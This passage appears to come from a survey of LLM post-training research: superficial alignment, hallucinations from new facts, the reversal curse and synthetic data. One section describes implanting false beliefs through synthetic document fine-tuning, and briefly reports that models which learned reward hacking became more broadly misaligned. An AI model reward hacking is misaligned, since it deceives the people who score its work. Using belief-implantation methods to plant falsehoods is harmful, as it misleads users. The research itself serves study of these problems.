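Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of the change is superficial. They call knowledge superficial if a model can acquire it by changing only $W$, the matrix that produces the logits after the last layer. Changing $W$ can swap one token for another, but it can't alter how the model combines information from earlier in the text.

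They trained only an addition to $W$ in Llama-2 base models, to match the next-token probabilities of the official chat versions. The training minimised the KL divergence, with the chat model's distribution as the first argument. They used the chat model's outputs as the target, rather than new data, so that the base model would gain nothing the chat model didn't have.

| | Base model | Output layer only | Chat model |
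|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics solved, 7B | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| School mathematics solved, 13B | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| True and informative answers, 7B | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| True and informative answers, 13B | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful requests answered, 7B | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests answered, 13B | 80% | 0% | 0% |

On average, the output layer recovered 58 percent of the gain in mathematics and 78 percent of the gain in truthfulness. It recovered all of the gain in safety and in avoiding toxic text. The modified base model matched the chat model almost exactly over about the first ten tokens of an answer and less closely after that.

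In one of their examples, a customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen small cheesecakes at $55. The base model added the three prices and got $203. With the new output layer, it began with "To find the total cost", multiplied each price by the right quantity, and then added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. The chat model got the correct answer, 694. The new opening led the model to work in steps, and only the final addition was wrong. Chen and colleagues attribute that error to the limits of the output layer, though a single wrong digit could also be chance.

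The percentages depend on where the line between shallow and deep changes falls, and placing it at the output layer is somewhat arbitrary. The output matrix of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 has about 131 million entries, many more than a small LoRA adapter, so changing it isn't a small change by parameter count. A LoRA adapter in the middle layers would count as deep by this definition, however few parameters it had.

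### The shortest program that reaches a score

By 2025 the two sides were using "superficial" in different senses. Some researchers meant that a model needs few examples, others that few weights have to change, and others that a prompt is enough. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) proposed measuring all three by the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches a given score.

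They define a task $T$ by its possible inputs and outputs, a distribution $p$ over inputs $x$, and a function $S$ that scores each output. For school mathematics, $S$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score of a program $P$ is its average over the inputs:

$$\mathrm{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\,[S(x, P(x))]$$

The complexity of the task at a score of $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

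$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta\}$$

A program that solves 90 percent of school mathematics problems on its own would presumably be very long, since it would have to deal with English, planning and arithmetic. It could be much shorter if it could call on a language model that already does these things. If $P_\theta$ is a program with free access to a model's weights $\theta$, the complexity of the task given the model is

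$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

The difference between the two, $C(T_\delta) - C(T_\delta \mid \theta)$, is the amount of information the model contains about the task. A model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if a program of at most $b$ bits can reach the score $\delta$, that is, if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \le b$. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a pre-trained model is adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest with a small $b$ and a high $\delta$. Vergara-Browne and colleagues found no principled cutoff for "small" or "high", so they plotted the whole curve of program length against score.

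Their measure generalises Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Neither can be computed in general, but the length of any program that reaches the score is an upper bound on the complexity, so they built many programs and kept the shortest that reached it. Each program was a Python script plus any data it needed. Its length didn't include the model itself or standard software libraries.

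### Examples, weights and prompts as programs

There are three ways to build such a program, one for each of the older arguments. In the first, the program contains compressed training examples and code that fine-tunes the model on them. Arithmetic coding uses the model's predictions to compress the examples, storing a token in about $-\log_2 p$ bits if the model gives it a probability of $p$. The stored size of an example is then about the model's total loss on it, measured in bits, so examples to which the model already assigns high probability take up very little space. At a perplexity of 4, a token takes two bits and a 100-token answer takes 25 bytes. The program decompresses one batch, trains on it, and uses the improved model to decompress the next.

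A program can also contain the result of training instead of the examples, stored as the entries of a LoRA adapter at 16 bits or fewer each. A rank-4 adapter for a single GPT-3 matrix has 98,304 entries, which would take about 197 kilobytes at 16 bits each. Or the program can leave the weights unchanged and contain a compressed prompt with a few worked examples or a description of the task, as in URIAL.

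Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. For most experiments they used each model as it was after its first stage of pre-training. The tasks were school mathematics problems from GSM8K, English-to-French translation, and IFEval, which checks whether answers obey rules such as using no commas. Prompts produced the best very short programs, small sets of examples produced the best medium-length ones, and adapters produced the best long ones.

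| Model and task | Program length | Score without adaptation | Score with the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 545 bytes | at most 29.6% | 72.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B, mathematics | 151 kilobytes | at most 29.6% | 78.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B, translation | 499 bytes | 22.6 BLEU | 34.4 BLEU |

BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. A 151-kilobyte file is about the size of a small photograph, whereas the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model alone had trained on about 24 terabytes of text. On IFEval, all three models scored best with programs of just over 1.25 megabytes.

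In the 545-byte program, the most striking of these, the script must take up at least 354 bytes, judging by the script sizes listed for each method. That leaves at most about 190 bytes for examples or a prompt, which is too few to teach arithmetic even with very good compression. The large model must already have been able to solve most of the problems, and the program only had to get it to do so.

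Vergara-Browne and colleagues also used the curves to answer critics. Raghavendra and colleagues had shown that a few examples don't bring a model to its best score, but this doesn't contradict the new definition, which specifies the score to be reached. Even the largest programs barely improved on 78.4 percent, so scoring much higher may take far more information. Training only the output layer gave longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives. Vergara-Browne and colleagues see no reason to count only what a model can learn in its last layer as superficial.

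### What post-training makes easier

Next they compared models with random weights, after pre-training and after post-training. With random weights, the best program for Olmo 3 7B solved 1.1 percent of the mathematics problems. After pre-training, the best program solved 67.6 percent, but that required about 625 kilobytes, and the best IFEval score required about 3 megabytes. SmolLM3's mathematics score levelled off only at about 6.2 gigabytes. After post-training, making programs longer than about 1.25 kilobytes hardly improved either model's scores. Post-training also raised the best scores, with SmolLM3's in mathematics going from 58.4 to 82.8 percent.

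So pre-training makes a high score possible, and post-training makes it reachable with very little further effort. The direction of this result is believable, but its size is less certain. All the measured lengths are upper bounds, and the 6.2 gigabytes must be a very loose one. That is roughly the size of all 3 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the program contained a complete fine-tuned model. But Vergara-Browne and colleagues put the mathematics training set at about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes, and a much shorter program could produce the same weights by containing this data and repeating the training.

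The comparison also covers more than supervised fine-tuning. Post-training for these models included other methods, such as reinforcement learning for Olmo 3. If the pre-trained versions were again those from the end of the first stage, the comparison also includes mid-training, which for SmolLM3 was another 3.2 trillion tokens. Post-training also included training data for both mathematics and IFEval, and a model already trained for a test needs few further instructions. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this training data may explain part of the effect.

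### Little information, large effects

The reformulation settles part of the dispute. Adding a small amount of information can greatly change what a model does for its users, as the jump from under 30 to over 70 percent with 545 bytes shows. The rising scores that Raghavendra and colleagues found are compatible with this. At two bits per token, 7,500 answers of 100 tokens each would take up less than 190 kilobytes, so their whole curve for mathematics may lie in the range considered small in the newer work. The evidence on these tasks supports the hypothesis if "superficial" means that fine-tuning adds little information compared with pre-training, but the mathematics results contradict it if the word means that fine-tuning affects only style.

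A short program may still be hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues counted only the finished program, not the work of making it. They trained their mathematics adapters on 395,000 examples, and a developer with only as much data as a small adapter holds couldn't have produced the same adapter. *LIMA*'s claim about small datasets is therefore stronger than their claim about short programs, and their results don't establish it. Later work such as s1 and LIMO extended *LIMA*'s claim to reasoning, using small sets of long worked solutions.

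*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes. These figures are upper bounds too.

Nor does a short program prove that the model learned nothing new. At 50 bytes apiece, 151 kilobytes could hold about 3,000 short facts. To tell whether training brings out an ability or teaches one, it helps to look at how the loss falls during training. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, add up how much worse the model predicts each new training example than the finished model predicts fresh ones:

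$$\mathrm{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[\,\ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\,\right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the loss starts at 10 bits per answer and ends at 2. If the loss falls steadily over the first 20 examples and then stays level, the total is about 80 bits, which suggests that the model already had the ability. If the loss takes 1,000 examples to fall, the total is about 4,000 bits, and the model probably had to learn something. Developers can calculate this total from an ordinary training run, which they can't do for the length of the shortest program, but the total depends on the training method as well as on the model.

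Donoway and colleagues developed the measure with proofs and toy models, and two of their results matter for language models. First, learning a format causes a brief, early drop in the loss that is easy to mistake for learning a skill. Second, because the measure averages over all inputs, learning something that matters only for rare inputs, such as a completely new fact about one obscure person, barely changes it.

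## Why new facts are hard to add

Fine-tuning on a few hundred bytes of data can bring out a skill that the base model already has, but fine-tuning can't bring out a fact that the model lacks. Xue and colleagues found that repeating the example that states such a fact helps little. Learning new facts can also make the model wrong about things it used to get right.

### Sorting questions by what the model knows

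Nobody can read a list of known facts off a model's weights, so Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found out by asking. They took questions built from Wikidata, a public database of facts, such as "Where is Paris located?". They put each question to PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, after four worked examples of the same kind, and repeated this with ten different sets of examples. Each time they recorded one answer made by always taking the most probable token and 16 answers drawn at random, which makes 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories, a method they call SliCK:

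| Category | Most probable answer | Randomly drawn answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always correct | Not considered | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes correct | Not considered | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never correct | Sometimes correct | 17% |
| Unknown | Never correct | Never correct | 36% |

For example, when asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model sometimes gave the correct answer, Punta Gorda, and sometimes Belmopan, so this fact counts as "maybe known".

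Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size that contained different shares of facts it didn't know. The test questions were about other facts, which the model could only have learned in pre-training, so they treated lower test accuracy as a sign of hallucination.

The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy was usually best after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other facts was lower. A simple formula fits the results well:

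$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

$N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples the model has learned so far, and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. Learning an unknown example lowers accuracy by about as much as learning a known one raises it.

The damage was largest when the training set contained only unknown facts. A model trained on such a set answered 95.6 percent of the highly known test questions correctly when training stopped at the best point, but only 55.8 percent after 50 epochs. The harm also spread to kinds of questions absent from the training data. For example, learning the locations of unfamiliar places made the model worse at saying who founded a company, though this effect was less than half as large.

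Stopping training early or removing the unknown examples avoided most of the harm. Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". When half the training questions were unknown, this raised accuracy from 43.0 percent on all questions to 61.8 percent on the questions the model still answered, and accuracy no longer fell as training continued. But the model answered only 58.7 percent of the questions, so the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 43 to about 36 percent.

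Models trained only on maybe-known facts scored higher overall than models trained only on highly known facts (43.6 percent versus 40.5 percent), because they did much better on other maybe-known facts. So fine-tuning can help a model recall facts it knows unreliably, even though it is poor at adding new ones. All of these results come from fine-tuning a single model.

### What happens to untouched facts

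In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with open models and looked for the cause. They use "hallucination" narrowly, to mean a wrong answer to a question the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their training set had 8,000 highly known and 8,000 unknown facts, and they tested the models on other highly known facts. Most of their figures are for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, but two larger models behaved the same way.

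In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the question-and-answer format, and its accuracy on the untouched facts peaked at 93 percent. Then it began to learn the unknown facts, and accuracy on the untouched ones fell by about 15 points. The fall stopped once the model had learned the unknown facts. When Kaplan and colleagues left the unknown facts out of the training set, accuracy did not fall, so the unknown facts caused the drop, not fine-tuning itself.

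They then tried training only some of the weights. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Earlier research suggests that the feed-forward parts store much of a model's factual knowledge.

| Weights trained | New facts learned | Known facts in training set | Untouched known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
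| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| All, without unknown facts in the data | – | 99.9% | 95.8% |

With attention-only training, the model learned the format but almost none of the new facts, and it kept nearly all of the old ones. This method suits developers who only want to change how a model answers.

For developers who also want the new facts, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, in which an earlier copy of the model is the teacher. They trained the model on the known facts for one epoch, froze a copy, and continued training on all the facts with a penalty for moving away from the copy's next-token distribution:

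$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_{\text{student}})$$

Here $L_{\text{task}}$ is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, is the weight of the penalty. The student can still learn new facts that the teacher doesn't know. If we ignore a temperature setting in the penalty, the loss at each token is lowest when the student's distribution is the average of the teacher's distribution and one that puts all probability on the correct token. The correct token then has a probability of at least one half, which is enough for the student to produce it.

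With self-distillation, accuracy on untouched facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. Methods that restrict the weights directly (LoRA, weight decay and penalties for moving away from earlier weights) left accuracy on untouched facts between 78 and 84 percent, compared with 91 percent for self-distillation.

Most fine-tuning data doesn't consist of bare facts, so Kaplan and colleagues also trained the Qwen model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca:

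| Training | Answers preferred | Untouched facts, change from peak | Untouched facts, change from start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50.5% | −7.4 points | −2.6 points |
| Self-distillation | 52.3% | −1.7 points | +3.1 points |
| Attention only | 47.2% | −0.9 points | +4.3 points |

The base model's answers scored 38.8 percent on the same preference test. On this more realistic data, standard fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy early in training, then lowered it to slightly below where it started. Most of the decline was the loss of that early improvement.

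### Habit, capacity or interference

There are three main explanations for why new facts damage old ones. The first is habit. Every training example rewards giving an answer, even one the model hasn't learned, so the model learns to answer whether or not it has the relevant facts. The second is limited capacity, in which case new facts replace old ones as the model nears the limit of what it can store. The third is interference. Similar names have similar internal representations, so changing the answer for one name also changes the answer for others.

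Kaplan and colleagues tested these explanations by inventing up to a million places and teaching the model which country each was in. Some places had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on untouched facts fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, it never fell by more than 4 points for any number of new facts. If capacity were the problem, a million facts about random identifiers should have done similar damage.

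They also made names of intermediate similarity by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with random ones. The table gives the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the cosine similarity to real cities in the base model's last layer.

| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Fall in accuracy on untouched facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
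| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

To explain the pattern, Kaplan and colleagues treat the model as a memory that pairs a vector $k$ for each subject with a vector $u$ for each answer. One training step on a new subject $j$ with answer $a$ changes the logit of an answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by

$$\delta_y = \eta\,\langle u_y,\; u_a - \bar{u}\rangle\,\langle k_j, k_h\rangle$$

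where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar{u}$ is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. As in Ren and Sutherland's formula, the effect is a push multiplied by a similarity. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the two names have similar vectors. One such push is small, but thousands of them can add up to more than the lead that "Italy" has over the other answers. Facts that the model holds with little confidence should therefore go first.

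This is good evidence for interference and against limited capacity. It is weaker evidence against habit, because a model that learned to guess about unfamiliar place names might also guess about real ones, but might not do so after training on random identifiers, which look nothing like place names. The "I don't know" experiment doesn't distinguish interference from habit either, because changing the answers removed both the new facts and the reward for guessing.

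Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe a somewhat different mechanism. They trained models on questions about invented people, covering four types of fact, such as university and year of birth. When all the training facts of one type were new, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. Including some known facts of the same type in the training set made the drop considerably smaller. After training on new facts, the models gave less attention to the person's name in the question and more to the surrounding words. Adding a small amount of known data near the end of training restored the attention to names and reduced the errors.

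These two accounts may be compatible. Kaplan and colleagues found the same forgetting when they trained only the feed-forward parts, so this forgetting doesn't require changes to the attention weights. But what a model attends to also depends on the output of its feed-forward parts, so it can change even if the attention weights don't.

### Training only on what the model can recall

Removing unknown facts is simple when each example is a single fact. Answers in real instruction data are longer and may mix familiar and unfamiliar claims. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, therefore rewrote such answers to contain only what the base model could recall. Their method, Recall Rewrite, has four steps:

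1. GPT-5-mini splits an answer into separate claims and writes five questions about each claim that requires knowledge.
2. The base model answers each question twice.
3. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions got an answer that supports it and at most two got an answer that contradicts it.
4. GPT-5-mini rewrites the answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

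Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 conversation openings from Open Assistant, a collection written by volunteers. For Qwen3-4B, the main base model in the study, 79.4 percent of the claims that required knowledge remained. They then asked the fine-tuned models to describe 500 varied subjects and write biographies of 500 people. A GPT model checked each claim against web pages or Wikipedia.

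| Training answers | Refusals, subjects | Supported claims, subjects | Share supported, subjects | Refusals, people | Supported claims, people | Share supported, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 8,059 | 76.6% | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| Base model's own (FLAME) | 6 | 7,882 | 73.0% | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Base model's own, fact-checked (Evidence Rewrite) | 1 | 7,842 | 80.1% | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
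| Original, minus low-confidence claims (UNIT) | 0 | 8,111 | 81.2% | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Original, minus claims not recalled (Recall Rewrite) | 55 | 6,157 | 84.2% | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |
| Qwen's own post-trained model, for comparison | 85 | 8,722 | 85.9% | 243 | 6,100 | 60.5% |

Recall Rewrite gave the most reliable answers of the five methods, but the model refused to write half of the biographies, and the number of supported claims about people also fell by half. Unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. The biographies it wrote had about ten supported claims each, the same as before, and about eight unsupported ones instead of 18. The model trained on the original answers had been wrong about almost all the people this model refused to write about. Among the varied subjects, however, it also refused some well-known ones.

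The biographies' score on FActScore, a common measure of factual accuracy, rose from 34.1 to 76.4. This overstates the gain, because a refusal counts as fully supported here.

The model also became too cautious elsewhere. It refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for creative writing. In a set of questions where half asked about things that don't exist, it refused 79 percent of the unanswerable ones, up from 51 percent, but a larger share of its refusals than before were to answerable questions. Its average score on tests of coding, mathematics, instruction following and common misconceptions fell by less than a point. Qwen's own model refused about as many biographies and still made more than twice as many supported claims, so the loss of detail can be avoided, but that model had far more training data and further stages of post-training.

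To test the cause directly, Becker and colleagues varied only the share of known claims in the training answers. Each version of the training set had the same prompts, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals:

| Known claims among those requiring knowledge | Refusals, people | Share supported, people |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% |

All three models saw the same number of refusals in training, but only the first refused often. This fits the habit explanation. If the training answers contain only claims the model knows, and the refusals are for prompts where it lacked the knowledge, the model can learn when to refuse. When half the claims are unknown, that contrast mostly disappears. The result suggests that removing some of the unknown claims may not help much, though it comes from one model and the answers differed somewhat in length.

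### Storing a fact and retrieving it

These methods protect old facts, but most of them don't help add new ones. Kaplan and colleagues' models could answer the training questions for about 95 percent of the new facts, but answering the exact questions used in training is a weak test of whether a model can use a fact.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, showed how large the difference can be. They trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography had six sentences, giving the person's date of birth, place of birth, university, subject, employer and place of work. They fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half of the people and tested them on the other half. A model that had memorised the biographies almost perfectly still could not answer most questions about the second half:

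| Biographies of each person in pre-training | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, sentences in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, sentences in varying order | 96.6% |

Even the 9.7 percent came mostly from dates of birth, which always directly followed the name. A larger model trained on the single biographies 1,350 times did no better.

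To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict facts about a person from the model's internal state at different points in the biography. After pre-training on one biography per person, the state just after the name contained almost no information about the employer, and the classifiers could predict the employer only right before it appeared in the text. The model had in effect linked the employer to everything that came before it, such as the date of birth and the university, but a question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" gives only the name. After pre-training on five varied biographies per person, the classifiers could predict all six facts almost perfectly right after the name.

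Fine-tuning on questions could not fix this afterwards. But when the pre-training data included questions about half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6 percent of questions about the other half, even with only one biography per person. Varied biographies of some people also improved answers about people with only one. A large base model has already been trained on varied text about millions of subjects, so it may need fewer versions of each new fact than these small models did. Allen-Zhu and Li recommended rewriting important pre-training text in several ways, and developers now rephrase web text on a large scale.

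### The reversal curse

Different wordings are not enough if they always state a fact in the same direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, each stated in 30 wordings. For some facts, every wording put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". When asked who fit the description, the model gave the correct name 96.7 percent of the time. For other facts, every wording put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When asked who fit one of these descriptions, the model never gave the correct name, and it assigned that name no higher probability than a random one.

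The loss function explains fairly well why a model trained on "A is B" may not learn "B is A". The model learns to predict B after A, but nothing trains it to predict A after B. Question-answer pairs have the same limitation because the loss usually covers only the answer. Models can easily reverse the statement if it is in the prompt, though.

The same pattern seems to occur with real facts. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows what was in GPT-4's training data.

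Later work found ways to reduce the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model with a different training objective, reached about 80 percent on a reversal test where Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both normal and reversed word order, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact. Their models did much better on reversed questions.

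In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined what such remedies change inside a model. They trained models to restore hidden parts of each statement. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model trained this way correctly answered 45 percent of reversed questions about invented celebrities, but it answered none when training never required it to restore the name that came first in the statement. The model's internal representations of a fact and its reverse were far apart, as if it had stored two separate facts. The tests could only detect simple relationships between the two, so a more complicated link is possible. In practice, training data has to cover both directions.

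### Turning a small library into a large one

Company documents and specialist books often state a fact only once. In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) used a model to write the missing variations in how such facts are stated. They started with 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. In their method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 lists the people, places and concepts in a text, then writes about how groups of two or three of them are related in that text. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 times as many as the source.

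Yang and colleagues continued pre-training Llama 3 8B on this material, mixed with ordinary pre-training text. They tested it on 4,609 four-option multiple-choice questions about the sources. For comparison, they let the models look up passages from the sources, a method called retrieval.

| | Without the sources | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.5% | 60.4% |
| Llama 3 8B after EntiGraph | 56.2% | 62.6% |

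Training on the synthetic text recovered 80 percent of the accuracy gain from retrieval, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens. Training on the original texts alone made the model slightly worse than before. Training on simple paraphrases helped, but accuracy grew much more slowly with the amount of text, and Yang and colleagues stopped at 38 million tokens of paraphrases.

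EntiGraph adds no information that wasn't in the sources. Yang and colleagues explain the gain with a simplified model of training, in which the language model memorises only the connections that a text states. If a book connects A with B in one chapter and B with C in another, the language model learns both connections but not the one between A and C. EntiGraph writes text that states the missing connection. Accuracy then keeps rising until the synthetic text covers everything that follows from the source.

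After this training, ordinary instruction tuning was enough to let the model use what it had learned. For example, it could summarise an article when given only the title and author. Retrieval is still often easier, since it needs no training and developers can replace an outdated document at any time.

### Implanting beliefs with synthetic documents

A harder test is to replace something the model already knows. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with synthetic document fine-tuning. They began with a several-paragraph description of a world where a false claim is true, such as that people usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. A model then planned and wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and trained a LoRA adapter for Llama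 3.3 70B Instruct. Without the web texts and a special tag at the start of each synthetic document, the model tended to bring up the false claim in unrelated conversations.

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, and tested whether the model treated them like its existing knowledge. The trained models used the claims in related tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They mostly maintained the claims when told in a prompt that they had just been trained on something false, and when another model argued against the claim over four turns. Models that had only read the claim in a prompt also used it in tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. The researchers excluded ambiguous answers, which may make the beliefs look somewhat firmer than they were.

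Training on varied documents again generalised better than training on paraphrases of the description. Claims that contradict basic knowledge were much less stable. A model trained on the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but it could identify the claim as false when asked to find errors in a text.

More recent work has used similar amounts of data. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) used 10,000 documents per fact and trained for one epoch. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) used about 56,000 documents, or 200 million tokens, to try to implant the more general idea that reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) is compatible with good behaviour. The model still became misaligned more broadly when it learned to reward hack, so training on many documents doesn't guarantee that a belief will affect everything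 it should.

Synthetic documents train a model with the same cross-entropy loss as question-answer pairs, and Slocum and colleagues used them with LoRA on a model that had already gone through post-training. So neither the loss function nor the stage of training prevents fine-tuning from adding facts. Ordinary fine-tuning data lacks enough varied evidence for each fact, since it often states a fact only once, in one wording and one direction. Adding a fact about an unfamiliar subject may take far fewer documents than overturning an existing belief, but it still takes a lot of data by the standards of fine-tuning. EntiGraph produced about 1.7 million tokens for each source text, more than twice as many as in the whole LIMA dataset.

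## Writing training data with a stronger model

EntiGraph used a model to restate the facts in a small collection of documents. Question-answer pairs now come from a similar process. One model writes the answers, programs and other models check them, and the student model trains on the pairs that pass.

### Self-Instruct and Alpaca

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write training data for itself. They started with a pool of 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. In each round, a program showed GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by GPT-3, and GPT-3 wrote new ones. It then wrote inputs and outputs for each new instruction. For classification tasks, GPT-3 picked the label first and then wrote an input to match, because when it wrote inputs first, most had the same label. For example, for a task that involved finding grammar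 errors, it usually wrote correct sentences. The program rejected any new instruction whose wording overlapped too much with an existing one.

Self-Instruct produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 input-output pairs. One of the researchers checked 200 of the instructions, each with one pair. The instruction described a valid task in 92 percent of cases, but the output was correct in only 58 percent, and the instruction, input and output were all correct in 54 percent. Even so, fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data raised its score on 119 unseen tasks, measured by overlap with reference answers, from 6.8 to 39.9, close to the 40.8 of an early InstructGPT model trained on human demonstrations. Most of the faulty outputs still had the right format, and the format was apparently most of what GPT-3 needed to learn.

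In Self-Instruct, GPT-3 was both teacher and student. *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used a stronger teacher. The researchers started from Self-Instruct's 175 tasks and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and its teacher 89 times. The test was small and used requests similar to the training data, so it doesn't show that the two models were equally capable. Alpaca's answers were short, like its teacher's. It also wrongly named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania.

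### Where the prompts come from

The Allen Institute's reasoning models are among the best documented recent examples of this process. *Olmo 3* lists 2.27 million fine-tuning examples for the 7-billion-parameter version:

| Kind of prompt | Examples | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and science | 956,835 | 42% |
| Coding | 669,354 | 30% |
| Chat and precise instructions | 448,769 | 20% |
| Languages other than English | 98,597 | 4% |
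| Safety | 89,642 | 4% |
| Other | 5,271 | 0.2% |

Many of these examples have the same prompt but different answers. Most of the prompts came from earlier public collections, including real conversations between users and chatbots. Models wrote others, such as requests from the point of view of invented people.

A model can also write instructions for existing answers. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) had a model write an instruction that each of a set of human-written web documents could answer. The model then selected the best pairs for training.

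Prompts written by a model tend to resemble each other. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company Pleias and several universities, reports that a single large model produced only a narrow range of questions, even when its instructions varied. The team therefore trained a separate model to write questions and drew the type, difficulty, language and kind of user at random for each one. One question in five called for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer; without them, the student would learn to answer everything.

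The choice of prompts can matter more than any later changes to them. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenThoughts-Agent*, tested each stage of a pipeline for training agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer. For each variant, they fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 records of a teacher model carrying out tasks. They compared 95 sources of tasks, and the resulting models solved between 0 and 32 percent of a set of software problems. Using a model to make the tasks harder or add requirements did not reliably improve results.

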